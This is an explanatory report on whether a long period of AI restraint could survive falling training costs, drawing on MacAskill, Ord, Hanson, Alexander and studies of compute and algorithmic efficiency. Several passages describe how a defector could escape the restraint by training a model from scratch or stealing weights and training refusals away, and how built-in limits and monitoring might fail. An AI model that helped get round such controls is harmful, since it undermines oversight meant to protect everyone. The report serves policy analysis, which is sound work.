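# The falling cost of training capable AI models during a long period of restraint

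## The long reflection and the argument from falling costs

The long reflection is a proposed period of decades, centuries or longer in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would put off irreversible choices while it worked out what to aim for. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, both then at Oxford, developed the idea between about 2018 and 2020. Very capable artificial intelligence would make many irreversible projects possible, so a long reflection would need a restraint, meaning rules, agreements and built-in limits on AI systems that keep such projects from starting.

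The argument from falling costs is a reason to doubt that a restraint of this kind could last. Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of producing a capable AI model. Only a few governments and companies can afford to produce one today, but many more actors may be able to long before the reflection is over, and any one of them might then build a model that the restraint does not cover.

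### Purpose, length and prohibitions

MacAskill's case for the long reflection starts from past moral errors. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects his early statements of it. In one, he pointed out that Aristotle spent his life on ethics and still thought slavery was justified. If such a careful thinker could be so wrong, people alive now probably hold views that later generations will find abominable, and a civilisation that settled other stars would take those views along. MacAskill proposed reducing the risk of extinction to "basically zero" and then letting perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value before committing to any one kind of future.

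Ord gave the idea its best-known form in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. He divides humanity's strategy into three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. In the passages reproduced in Formulalessness' *Reading List Preview* (2022), humanity would use the long reflection to seek a final answer about which future would be best. Where reason cannot settle a dispute, Ord would accept the best available compromise between the remaining views. He said in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that the phase could be "as long as it needs to be".

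Guesses at the length of the long reflection differ by a factor of ten thousand. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, "thousands or millions of years" from the researcher Wei Dai, and "perhaps" a million from MacAskill. In a 2018 interview, Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill called a million years "very little time indeed", because the Earth has half a billion to a billion habitable years left and the stars will burn for far longer. A million years is a tenth of one per cent of a billion, but this comparison counts only the time lost and leaves out any yearly chance that somebody breaks the pause. Over even two hundred years, that chance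 could matter far more than the delay.

Ord argues that humanity should be sufficiently confident in the broad shape of its aims before each bold action that could lock in substantial parts of its future. Robin Hanson, an economist who rejects the whole idea, quotes him at length in Overcoming Bias' *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. Ord's examples of such actions include genetic changes to human biology, and the Global Priorities Institute's example was an attempt to spread to the stars. MacAskill added an example that involves AI directly, in which people with obedient and very capable systems simply tell them to figure out what is right and do it. He called that "quite a reckless thing to do", although he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths to find.

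Much else could continue during the long reflection. MacAskill would welcome an end to poverty, better empirical knowledge and greater intelligence in that time, because these look good on almost any moral view. He would also have AI systems do moral philosophy and present arguments to people, who would make the judgements themselves. Very capable AI would therefore already exist during this kind of reflection, and people would know how to make more of it, so the pause could not depend on ignorance.

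Ord defines existential security as a place where existential risk is low "and stays low". The argument from falling costs is about whether the risk would stay low.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson argued in 2021 that many small local choices are correlated and, within a few decades, add up to broad, deep changes that could be undone only at enormous cost. These changes are ordinary, and nobody decides on them. Preventing them for centuries would, he argues, take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than guarding against a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war or asteroids, enough to deserve the name "world government". He adds that people would grow used to a static society and come to think it proper. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could veto its end, and the regime might last forever. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, which Hanson quotes,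 Felix Stocker had raised the related worry that only authoritarian institutions could stop individuals and groups from acting in their own rational self-interest for so long.

In *The Precipice*, Ord had already argued that a world government with a single point of control could itself raise existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. He guessed that the "bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" would better serve security. A more direct reply to Hanson appears in the comments on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum post about his article. One commenter argued that a long reflection can allow many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, so long as it forbids those that nobody could reverse even in principle. The response was that reversibility depends on the resources and coordination a reversal would take, and that if these can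 be large enough, it isn't clear that any choice short of total extinction is irreversible.

Hanson seems to me-too-broad readings of the proposal a serious critic, and to narrow ones a mild one.

His objection applies strongly to a plan to freeze society at large, but much less to a restraint that covers little beyond AI training. He allows that it might be possible "to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times". A restraint on AI is limited in area, but whether it is limited in time depends on how long the reflection has to be.

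Falling costs bring the two positions closer together than they look. Ord's minimum was meant to stop "actors in one or two countries" from putting everyone's future at risk. As long as training a dangerous model takes an enormous data centre, inspectors need to watch only a few sites. If a university machine room became enough, even the least intrusive effective inspections would have to cover every such room in the world, and Ord's minimum would start to resemble what Hanson warned of. Another commenter on the forum post thought that societies could delay technologies that are very expensive to develop and offer individuals no clear benefit, but cheaper training removes the first of those conditions.

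MacAskill said in 2018 that events were "very unlikely" to follow this plan, because billions of people in many nations seldom coordinate so carefully. He cited the eradication of smallpox as an exception.

### What a training run is

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. During training, computers feed the function a piece of text, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate. They repeat this over trillions of fragments, called tokens. Developers then train the model further on selected examples and feedback to shape how it answers and what it declines to do.

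A run consumes data, electricity, the labour of skilled engineers and, above all, time on specialised chips. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. For the common designs a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The six comes from about two operations per weight to make each guess and about four to work out the corrections. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 500 years to do that, so a developer would use about 6,000 of them for a month. If each chip rents for two dollars an hour, the computation costs close to $9 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments.

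The same bill can be written as a fraction:

cost of the run = FLOP required ÷ FLOP per dollar

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result, and better or cheaper chips increase the computation a dollar buys. If the first halves and the second doubles, the $9 million run costs a quarter as much, or $2.25 million.

Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the file in the example takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing and run the model on far less hardware than training required.

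### Caps on training and limits built into models

A cap on training forbids anyone to produce a model above some level, which the rule may state in FLOP or in measured capability. It applies to every training run, including one that starts from nothing, but inspectors can enforce it only if they know where the chips are and what they are being used for. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China move almost all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit, and together raise a shared ceiling on capability. If a cap is stated in FLOP, regulators would have to keep lowering it, because better algorithms let a run under the same limit produce a more capable model each year.

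Built-in limits apply to the models that people already use. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, add filters and monitoring, and keep the weights on secured machines. If nearly everyone relies on a handful of models with such limits, few people can get AI help with a forbidden project. The most ambitious limits also cover physical power. Alexander imagines a trustworthy AI that controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse if a leader tried to launch them during a coup.

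These limits are built into particular models' weights and the software around them. A group that trains a model from scratch, starting with random weights and using its own data and chips, inherits none of these limits and chooses what its model will refuse, if anything. Defection here means doing this outside the restraint. A thief who stole an existing model's weights might train the limits away at much lower cost. Good security could in principle prevent that theft, but it can't stop someone from training a new model.

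Limits built into the models in general use could still hinder a defector. The models might refuse to write the training code, or report a suspicious chip order to the authorities. The defector would then have to rely on human engineers and older tools, which would make the project slower and more expensive but still possible, since people trained capable models before they had such help.

### The argument in six premises

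1. The restraint must last for decades or more. This is false if a few years of thought, perhaps with AI doing much of the work, would give people enough confidence to act.

2. The cost of training a model of fixed capability keeps falling. This is false if progress in algorithms and chips stalls, whether at physical limits or because the restraint itself starves research, while the price is still high.

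3. As the cost falls, more actors can pay it, which researchers call the access effect. This is false if money is not what holds them back, for instance because a few states control every source of suitable chips and sell to nobody outside the agreement.

4. Each actor that can pay has some chance, every year, of training a model in breach of the restraint. This is false if the newcomers have no motive to do so, or are so sure of being caught that none of them tries.

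5. Those chances add up across actors and years, so that even a low hazard rate (the yearly chance of failure, given that the restraint has held so far) makes failure likely in the end. This is false if the combined chance shrinks fast enough, year after year, for its total over the whole period to stay small.

6. One successful defection can end the restraint. This is false if the authorities can find and disable the new model in time, or if their own systems are so much stronger that it gives its owner little power.

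The last premise has some support in MacAskill's 2018 interview. His most frightening case was a sudden leap in AI that left the long-run future to "the idiosyncratic preferences of just a small number of people". But he had in mind a group that gets there before everyone else, whereas a group that defects decades into a restraint may only match the best model from the year the restraint began. How much harm that model can do depends on what the defenders have been allowed to build since. If they were held at the starting level, the defector catches up with them. Defenders who were allowed to move ahead get some protection from their lead, though the research behind it may leak and make the next defection cheaper.

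Alexander's July 2026 version of the argument, in Astral Codex Ten, is much shorter and gives no rates. He writes that chips and algorithms get better every year, and that AIs that now need "city-sized data centers" may need "only academic-grade hardware tomorrow". He argues that agreements between rivals who do not trust each other would then become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks that some cheap measures would slow the process, but that stopping it entirely could take interventions that seem authoritarian or a general slowdown of economic progress.

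Alexander concludes from this that the parties should accomplish whatever the agreement is for before "a few decades are up", which is too short for Ord's centuries-long reflection. To allow a longer wait, he proposes giving AI systems the final say over the most dangerous levers once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the aims people intend. After that, he writes, going slowly is much less risky, and the AIs should have until 2100 if they need that long to be sure of the next step. The long wait would then depend on those systems being able to detect and stop a training run on academic-grade hardware.

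## The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability

Whether academic-grade hardware will one day be enough depends on how quickly the cost of a given capability falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023; final version published at the AI conference AAAI in 2025) offers a simple framework for that cost, in which a developer spends dollars on arithmetic operations and uses those operations to achieve performance.

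### From dollars to performance

Write i for the dollars a developer spends on computing for a training run, and b for the number of operations, in FLOP, that the money buys. Hardware price-performance is the function f_h that connects them:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency is the function f_a that leads from operations to the performance p of the finished model:

p = f_a(b)

Putting one into the other gives the whole chain:

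p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Capability means what the model can do in the world, such as write a working program, and it can appear rather suddenly while performance improves smoothly. The framework also assumes that the developer has enough data.

More dollars buy more operations, and more operations give better performance. Each year, the same money also buys more operations, and the same number of operations gives better performance. A university that spends a million dollars every year therefore trains better models over time, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. If the university only wants to match its first model, it needs less money each year, which they call the access effect.

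The two effects reduce to one calculation if progress acts like a multiplier on everybody's compute. Let g be the factor by which chips and algorithms together improve in a year. Then

cost after t years = cost today ÷ gᵗ

With g = 4, a model that costs $64 million to train today will cost $4 million in two years, so a laboratory with a steady budget of $4 million will be able to train it then. Some algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, and a single multiplier is too simple for those.

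Pilz and colleagues give two examples of falling training costs. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Costs therefore fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year in the first example and 3.2 in the second. The ImageNet figure fits separate measurements of progress in chips and image algorithms, which together give about 3.6. The GPT-3 figure is weaker evidence because it rests on the claim of a company that sold training services. Mosaic also knew from the start that its target was reachable, as any later defector would.

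### When the leaders stop

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders tend to stay ahead. In their illustration, a large investor is the first to train a model with some capability X. A company with a moderate budget reaches X later, and eventually an individual does too, but by then the large investor has a better model and may be able to use it for defence. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before others reach the same capability a "critical period", which governments can use to prepare.

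This conclusion depends on the leaders continuing to train. In the basic version of the framework, every actor spends a constant amount, benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and has only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues mostly relax these assumptions in the leaders' favour, since real leaders have raised their budgets quickly and kept many discoveries secret. But they add that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of new capabilities, and that in an extended pause the access effect would "gradually enable more actors to develop dangerous models".

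A small example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the leaders' last run before the restraint cost $1 billion, and a defector can spend $10 million. The yearly progress factors are 1.4 for hardware and 2.8 for algorithms, taken from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), and they multiply to 3.92. The table gives the best model each side can have, measured by what it would have cost to train in year 0, in millions of dollars.

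| Year | Leaders who keep spending $1 billion a run | Leaders frozen in year 0 | Defector with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 3,920 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 2 | 15,400 | 1,000 | 154 |
| 3 | 60,200 | 1,000 | 602 |
| 4 | 236,000 | 1,000 | 2,360 |
| 5 | 926,000 | 1,000 | 9,260 |

Leaders who keep training stay a hundred times ahead in every row. Frozen leaders lose their whole lead between the third and fourth years, and by the fifth the defector can train a model with about nine times the effective compute of theirs, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. In general,

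years until the defector catches up = ln(leaders' budget ÷ defector's budget) ÷ ln(g)

Because the time needed depends on the logarithm of the defector's budget, the budget matters far less than the rate of progress. A defector with $10 million would need 3.4 years, and one with $100,000 would need 6.7. These figures assume that costs keep falling by a factor of 3.92 a year, as they did when leading companies trained and experimented as fast as they could. A restraint would probably lower that factor. If it were 1.2, the defector with $10 million would need 25 years, which is long for a government but early in a reflection meant to last for centuries.

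The example is too gloomy in one respect. The frozen leaders have lost the lead in models, but they still have a hundred times the defector's budget. If somebody detects the defector in year 4 and the rules allow an emergency training run, the leaders could be far ahead again after some months. They could also run many more copies of their existing models, which Pilz and colleagues think could support defence even where better performance is no longer available. Both remedies need large stocks of chips kept ready, and those chips are an overhang if the restraint fails for another reason.

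A restraint could instead let the leaders advance slowly. If it allowed their effective compute to double every year while the general rate stayed at 3.92 times a year, the defector would catch up after about seven years. The lead lasts indefinitely only if the leaders are allowed to advance at least as fast as everyone else can.

### Diminishing returns and "meek" models

Even if leading developers keep training, their lead may matter less over time. Gundlach and colleagues argue that extra compute brings ever smaller improvements, so "meek" models, trained on a small, constant budget, eventually perform nearly as well as the best. *AI* (2026), a short research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, restates the argument for general readers and suggests that the advantage of a big budget may already have peaked.

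The argument starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula that links the compute C of a training run to the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute can remove. Halving the rest takes nearly 90 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues then imagine two developers who each start with a $1,000 run. One keeps spending $1,000 a run, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, and both benefit from the same progress in chips and algorithms. With their numbers, the gap in loss grows from zero to about 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much as the other developer. The timing depends on the scaling law. Under an older law with a smaller exponent, the gap peaks at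 about ten years.

The result assumes that both developers train on the same kind of data, that progress reaches everyone, and that loss is a fair guide to what a model can do. Gundlach and colleagues themselves doubt the first and last assumptions. Developers increasingly train models by trial and error on tasks, or on data that other models generate, and it is unclear whether a formula for models that imitate human text still holds for these methods. Models with nearly the same average loss can also differ greatly in ability. For example, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict text that requires it, but so little text does that learning them barely changes the average loss.

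The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But that comparison fixes the price of using a model, and a defector has to pay to train one. When they compared models of a fixed size, as a rough substitute for fixed training compute, the data were inconclusive, though the gap with the best models looked constant or growing.

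*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and others, shows that whether the gap between cheap and expensive models closes depends on how performance is measured. It proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

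The difference between two models can matter on one task and not on another. Suppose a cheap model gets 99% of single steps right and an expensive one 99.9%. On a test of single steps, hardly anyone would notice the difference. On a task where every step must be right, the cheap model has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps, and the expensive one about 690. Fogelson and colleagues give chess as a case where the limit is what matters. Stronger engines keep appearing, but any budget smartphone can already beat the world champion.

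During a long restraint, a lead helps with only some dangers. If a project only requires a model to pass a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the steps of making a weapon, cheap models will eventually reach it however far ahead the leaders are. If the defector has to win a contest, such as breaking into networks that a better model defends, the leaders' extra compute may keep protecting them. Fogelson and colleagues point out that secret algorithms could considerably slow the progress of cheap models, but their long-run result holds as long as shared progress does not stop altogether.

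### Three meanings of "frontier-equivalent"

"Frontier-equivalent" could refer to any of three levels of capability, and the costs of reaching them change very differently over time. In this report it means the starting frontier, the best model that existed when the restraint began, unless the text gives another reference date. That level is fixed, so the cost of reaching it falls at the full rate of progress. In the example above, matching it costs $1 billion in year 0 and about $1.1 million in year 5.

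The permitted frontier is the best model that the restraint allows at a given time. It is the level that matters when defenders rely on having the better model. Under a complete freeze, it is the same as the starting frontier. If the rules let the leaders' effective compute double every year, matching them in year 5 costs about $35 million.

The third level, the project threshold, is the capability an actor needs for some irreversible project. Nobody knows where it lies, and it may differ between projects. If it takes 10,000 times the effective compute of the starting frontier, a run at that level would cost $10 trillion in year 0 and still almost $11 billion in year 5, when a small company could afford to match the starting frontier. If it takes only a hundredth of the starting frontier's effective compute, the defector with $10 million could have reached it on the first day, and the restraint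 would have to stop people who already had the means.

Specialised models may become dangerous with particularly little training compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and that similar tools could help somebody design a biological weapon. The threshold for danger also depends on how well others can defend against the harm. A very capable protein model might still fail to find a cure for a poison that a weaker one helped to design, and in that case a defector could do irreversible harm with a model well below the permitted frontier.

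Evidence that the starting frontier is getting cheaper to reach therefore shows only that old capabilities spread. The argument that falling costs would make the restraint fail also requires that the starting frontier was already dangerous, or that defectors would go past it.

### The final run and the whole programme

Published training costs usually cover a single successful run. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives the total as 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. The main training on text took 2.664 million GPU-hours, teaching the model to handle long documents took 119,000, and the later training that shapes its answers took 5,000. The company used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which were made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of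 $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $5.576 million.

These figures are plausible, though some people doubted them when they came out. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the reported time, each chip would have needed to perform about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which such chips can do. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours using a slightly different method.

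Other developers' training runs used widely different amounts of computing time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips and performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, OpenAI's gpt-oss took 2.1 million GPU hours and Apertus-70B, a public Swiss model, took about 6 million. At the same $2 an hour, these four runs would cost between roughly $4 million and $62 million.

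DeepSeek-AI's report states that its total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The total covers only chip time, so it also excludes salaries and the cost of developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose answers the company used to train V3. V3 still counts as trained from scratch in the sense used here, because it did not start from R1's weights. But a defector without a comparable source of good answers would need to replace R1.

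Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how much the published figures omit. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. If DeepSeek's $5.6 million were a similar share of its total, the computing for the whole programme would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an illustration, since the ratios come from companies that were developing several products at once.

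A defector might manage with less, because much of the spending at the frontier goes on finding out what works. A follower can learn some of that from publications, rumours, former employees or the fact that somebody else succeeded. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a clearer example from biology, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Epoch AI also tentatively estimates that training on a stronger model's answers can reduce the compute needed several-fold. Decades into a restraint, a defector might find complete recipes in old papers. It might equally find that the best methods were never published and that the people who knew them had retired, in which case it would have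 to pay to repeat the failed experiments.

Staff costs also limit the access effect. Suppose that a programme needs $40 million of computing and a hundred people at $150,000 each for a year, $55 million in all. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the computing bill falls to $400,000, but the programme still costs $15.4 million, less than a fourfold reduction. After that, better chips hardly reduce the total. It falls much further only if the defector needs fewer people, because it can copy published code or have AI systems do the engineering. Limits built into AI systems that stop them from doing this work for the defector would therefore keep part of the cost high even if chips became almost free.

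Money may not be the tightest constraint. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money "has never been the problem for us", and that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the problem.

### Prices for using a model

The price that developers charge for using their models is easy to look up, but it has fallen faster than the cost of training. Gundlach and colleagues use a ninefold annual fall in price for a fixed level of performance, the slowest of several estimates, and assume a 3.92-fold annual fall in training cost. At those rates, a forecaster who used price in place of training cost would overstate the fall over five years by a factor of about 64.

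Some causes, such as cheaper chips, lower the cost of both training and using a model, while others lower only the cost of use. Engineers can store intermediate results so the model doesn't have to recompute them, or let a small model draft an answer that a larger one checks. Competition can also force sellers to accept lower profits, which reduces the price without any technical change. Gundlach and colleagues chose the slowest estimate partly to limit the influence of falling profits on their result.

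Developers can make a model cheaper to use by spending more on its training. Suppose that a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, performs as well as one with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion. The smaller model needs about a ninth as much computation to produce each token. But by the six-operations rule, training it takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth more than the 5.9 × 10²³ needed for the larger model.

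Small models that learn from large ones distort the comparison further. Epoch AI reports that human voters preferred GPT-5 to the cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, and thinks it plausible that OpenAI's mini models have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from. A customer who pays the mini price gets much of the benefit of the larger model's training without paying for it. A defector with no access to a large model has to train one first or do without that benefit. The price of use does indicate how many copies a defector could afford to run once it had a model.

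## How fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed

In the example of the frozen leaders, better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 a year. That figure matches the best-known study of past progress, but newer estimates range from just over 1 to 60 times a year. Nearly all these estimates cover years when developers were also using far more compute each year, and a restraint that capped compute would end that growth.

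Researchers measure the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute an older method would need to match a newer one. If the old method needs 3 × 10²² FLOP to train a model to a given level of performance and the new one needs 10²², the gain is 3. The method includes everything except compute, such as the model's design, the learning procedure and the balance between model size and amount of data. Most estimates also include the effect of better data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead.

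### Estimates of the yearly fall

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI. It fitted a formula to published results for 230 language models. In the formula, a model's error depends on its size, the amount of its training data and its date. Progress in algorithms is whatever the date explains after accounting for size and data. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a fixed error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.83-fold fall each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

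A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), cites two other figures close to this one. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year, and a study of the prices of open models found about 3×. But the first is only a guess, and the second is based on the cost of using models rather than training them. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date, when in fact the laboratories with the most compute often had the best algorithms too. Its lead author takes this weakness seriously. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, has shown that it could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

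Because prediction error is a poor guide to ability and any single test soon becomes too easy, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. In their formula a model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Once every model had a capability number, they could relate it to training compute:

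capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k stands for how much extra compute helps and b for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the small and large members of each generation by the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

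exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k. With the value from Llama 2 alone the factor is about 4, and with the value from Llama 3.1 it is about 20. A low k means that extra compute explains little of the improvement, which leaves the rest to be explained by better algorithms. The full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also followed the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, and got about 9× a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

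The highest recent estimate comes from a different method. For each level of capability, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) picks out the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, was about 60×. The author expects a fall of about 20× in the following year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 200×.

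Lines of this kind often rest on a handful of models, and Epoch AI says the method has sometimes produced falls of 30,000× a year. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader called the result an overestimate because developers increasingly tune models to the tests, test questions leak into training data, and newer models more often reason at length before they answer, which moves part of the compute from training to use. The reply was that the falls are still 16× to 26× a year at capability levels without the most doubtful models. Rohin Shah, a Rosetta Stone co-author, accepts that 3× is too low for this kind of progress.

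The last column of the table below, calculated from the third, shows how long better algorithms alone would take to cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of 100.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute | Years to a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 4.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Scores on many tests | 6× (1–50) | 2.6 |
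| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | Scores on many tests | 9× (3–40) | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All evidence, including later training | 10× (2–50) | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | Record-holders at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Record-holders at each level, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.1 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 study covers only the main training on text, while MIRI's figures also include the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful system. Developers have made large gains in this later stage since 2023.

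None of these rates could last for decades. The largest current training runs use about 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.83 each year, after twenty years the same job would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single chip of the kind in the earlier examples could do in four minutes. At MIRI's median of 16× a year, the job would take that chip less than a second after only ten years. The compute needed has to stop falling somewhere above that, and the human brain is the usual benchmark for this floor. For a long reflection, the floor may therefore matter more than whether the compute needed falls 3-fold or 16-fold in the first year.

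### Catching up and moving ahead

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that an existing model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the most capable models. Catch-up progress is usually faster because developers who are behind can learn from the leader's example.

A defector who wants to match the starting frontier needs only catch-up progress. If the project threshold is above anything a developer has built, the defector also needs frontier progress, and has to make some of it alone. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that leading models gained 0.55 capability units a year from compute and algorithms together, and would have gained about 0.3 a year from algorithms alone at fixed compute. So if the size of training runs had been frozen and research had continued unaffected, frontier capability could have kept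 rising at a little over half its actual speed.

The high catch-up rates since 2023 also depended on conditions that a restraint would change. Followers could train on the answers of new, stronger models as they kept arriving. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained from a larger one, BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the compute. Companies were also spending billions of dollars on better data. After a freeze, followers could still copy what the leaders already knew, and perhaps collect answers from the permitted models, but they would have no new, stronger models to learn from. I expect catch-up progress would be quick in the first years of a restraint and then slow to the rate at which people make new discoveries.

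### Experiments on old and new algorithms

How fast people make discoveries may depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain, and at first could account for very little of it.

Gundlach and colleagues began with a tiny language model of 3.6 million weights. They replaced one modern part at a time with its older counterpart and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. It needed 1.17 times as much with an older activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input. It needed 1.44 times as much with an older way of telling the model where each word stands in the text, and less than 1.05 times as much with older schedules for adjusting the size of the learning steps. The gains overlapped. If the effects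 of four of the changes had multiplied, a model with all four older parts would have needed 3.43 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Even after they added generous estimates from other papers for better data and other changes they did not test, their total gain was below 100×.

Comparing whole designs at several sizes revealed most of the missing gain. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and keep a running summary. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, can access every earlier token directly. It is a scale-dependent algorithm, with a compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 28 at 10¹⁷.

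A gain of this kind arises when the errors of two algorithms fall at different speeds as compute grows. Suppose that the old algorithm's error is proportional to C^(−α) and the new one's to C^(−β), with β larger than α. Setting the two errors equal shows that

compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(β/α − 1)

where C is the compute of the newer model's run. If β is a third larger than α, the exponent is 1/3, and every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. A curve with that exponent passes through both of the measured values above.

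The other large change whose benefit depends on scale was in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase into bigger models. In 2022, the DeepMind team that built the Chinchilla model found that data should grow in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per weight. The two methods are about equally good at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at the largest scales the newer one needs roughly a tenth as much compute.

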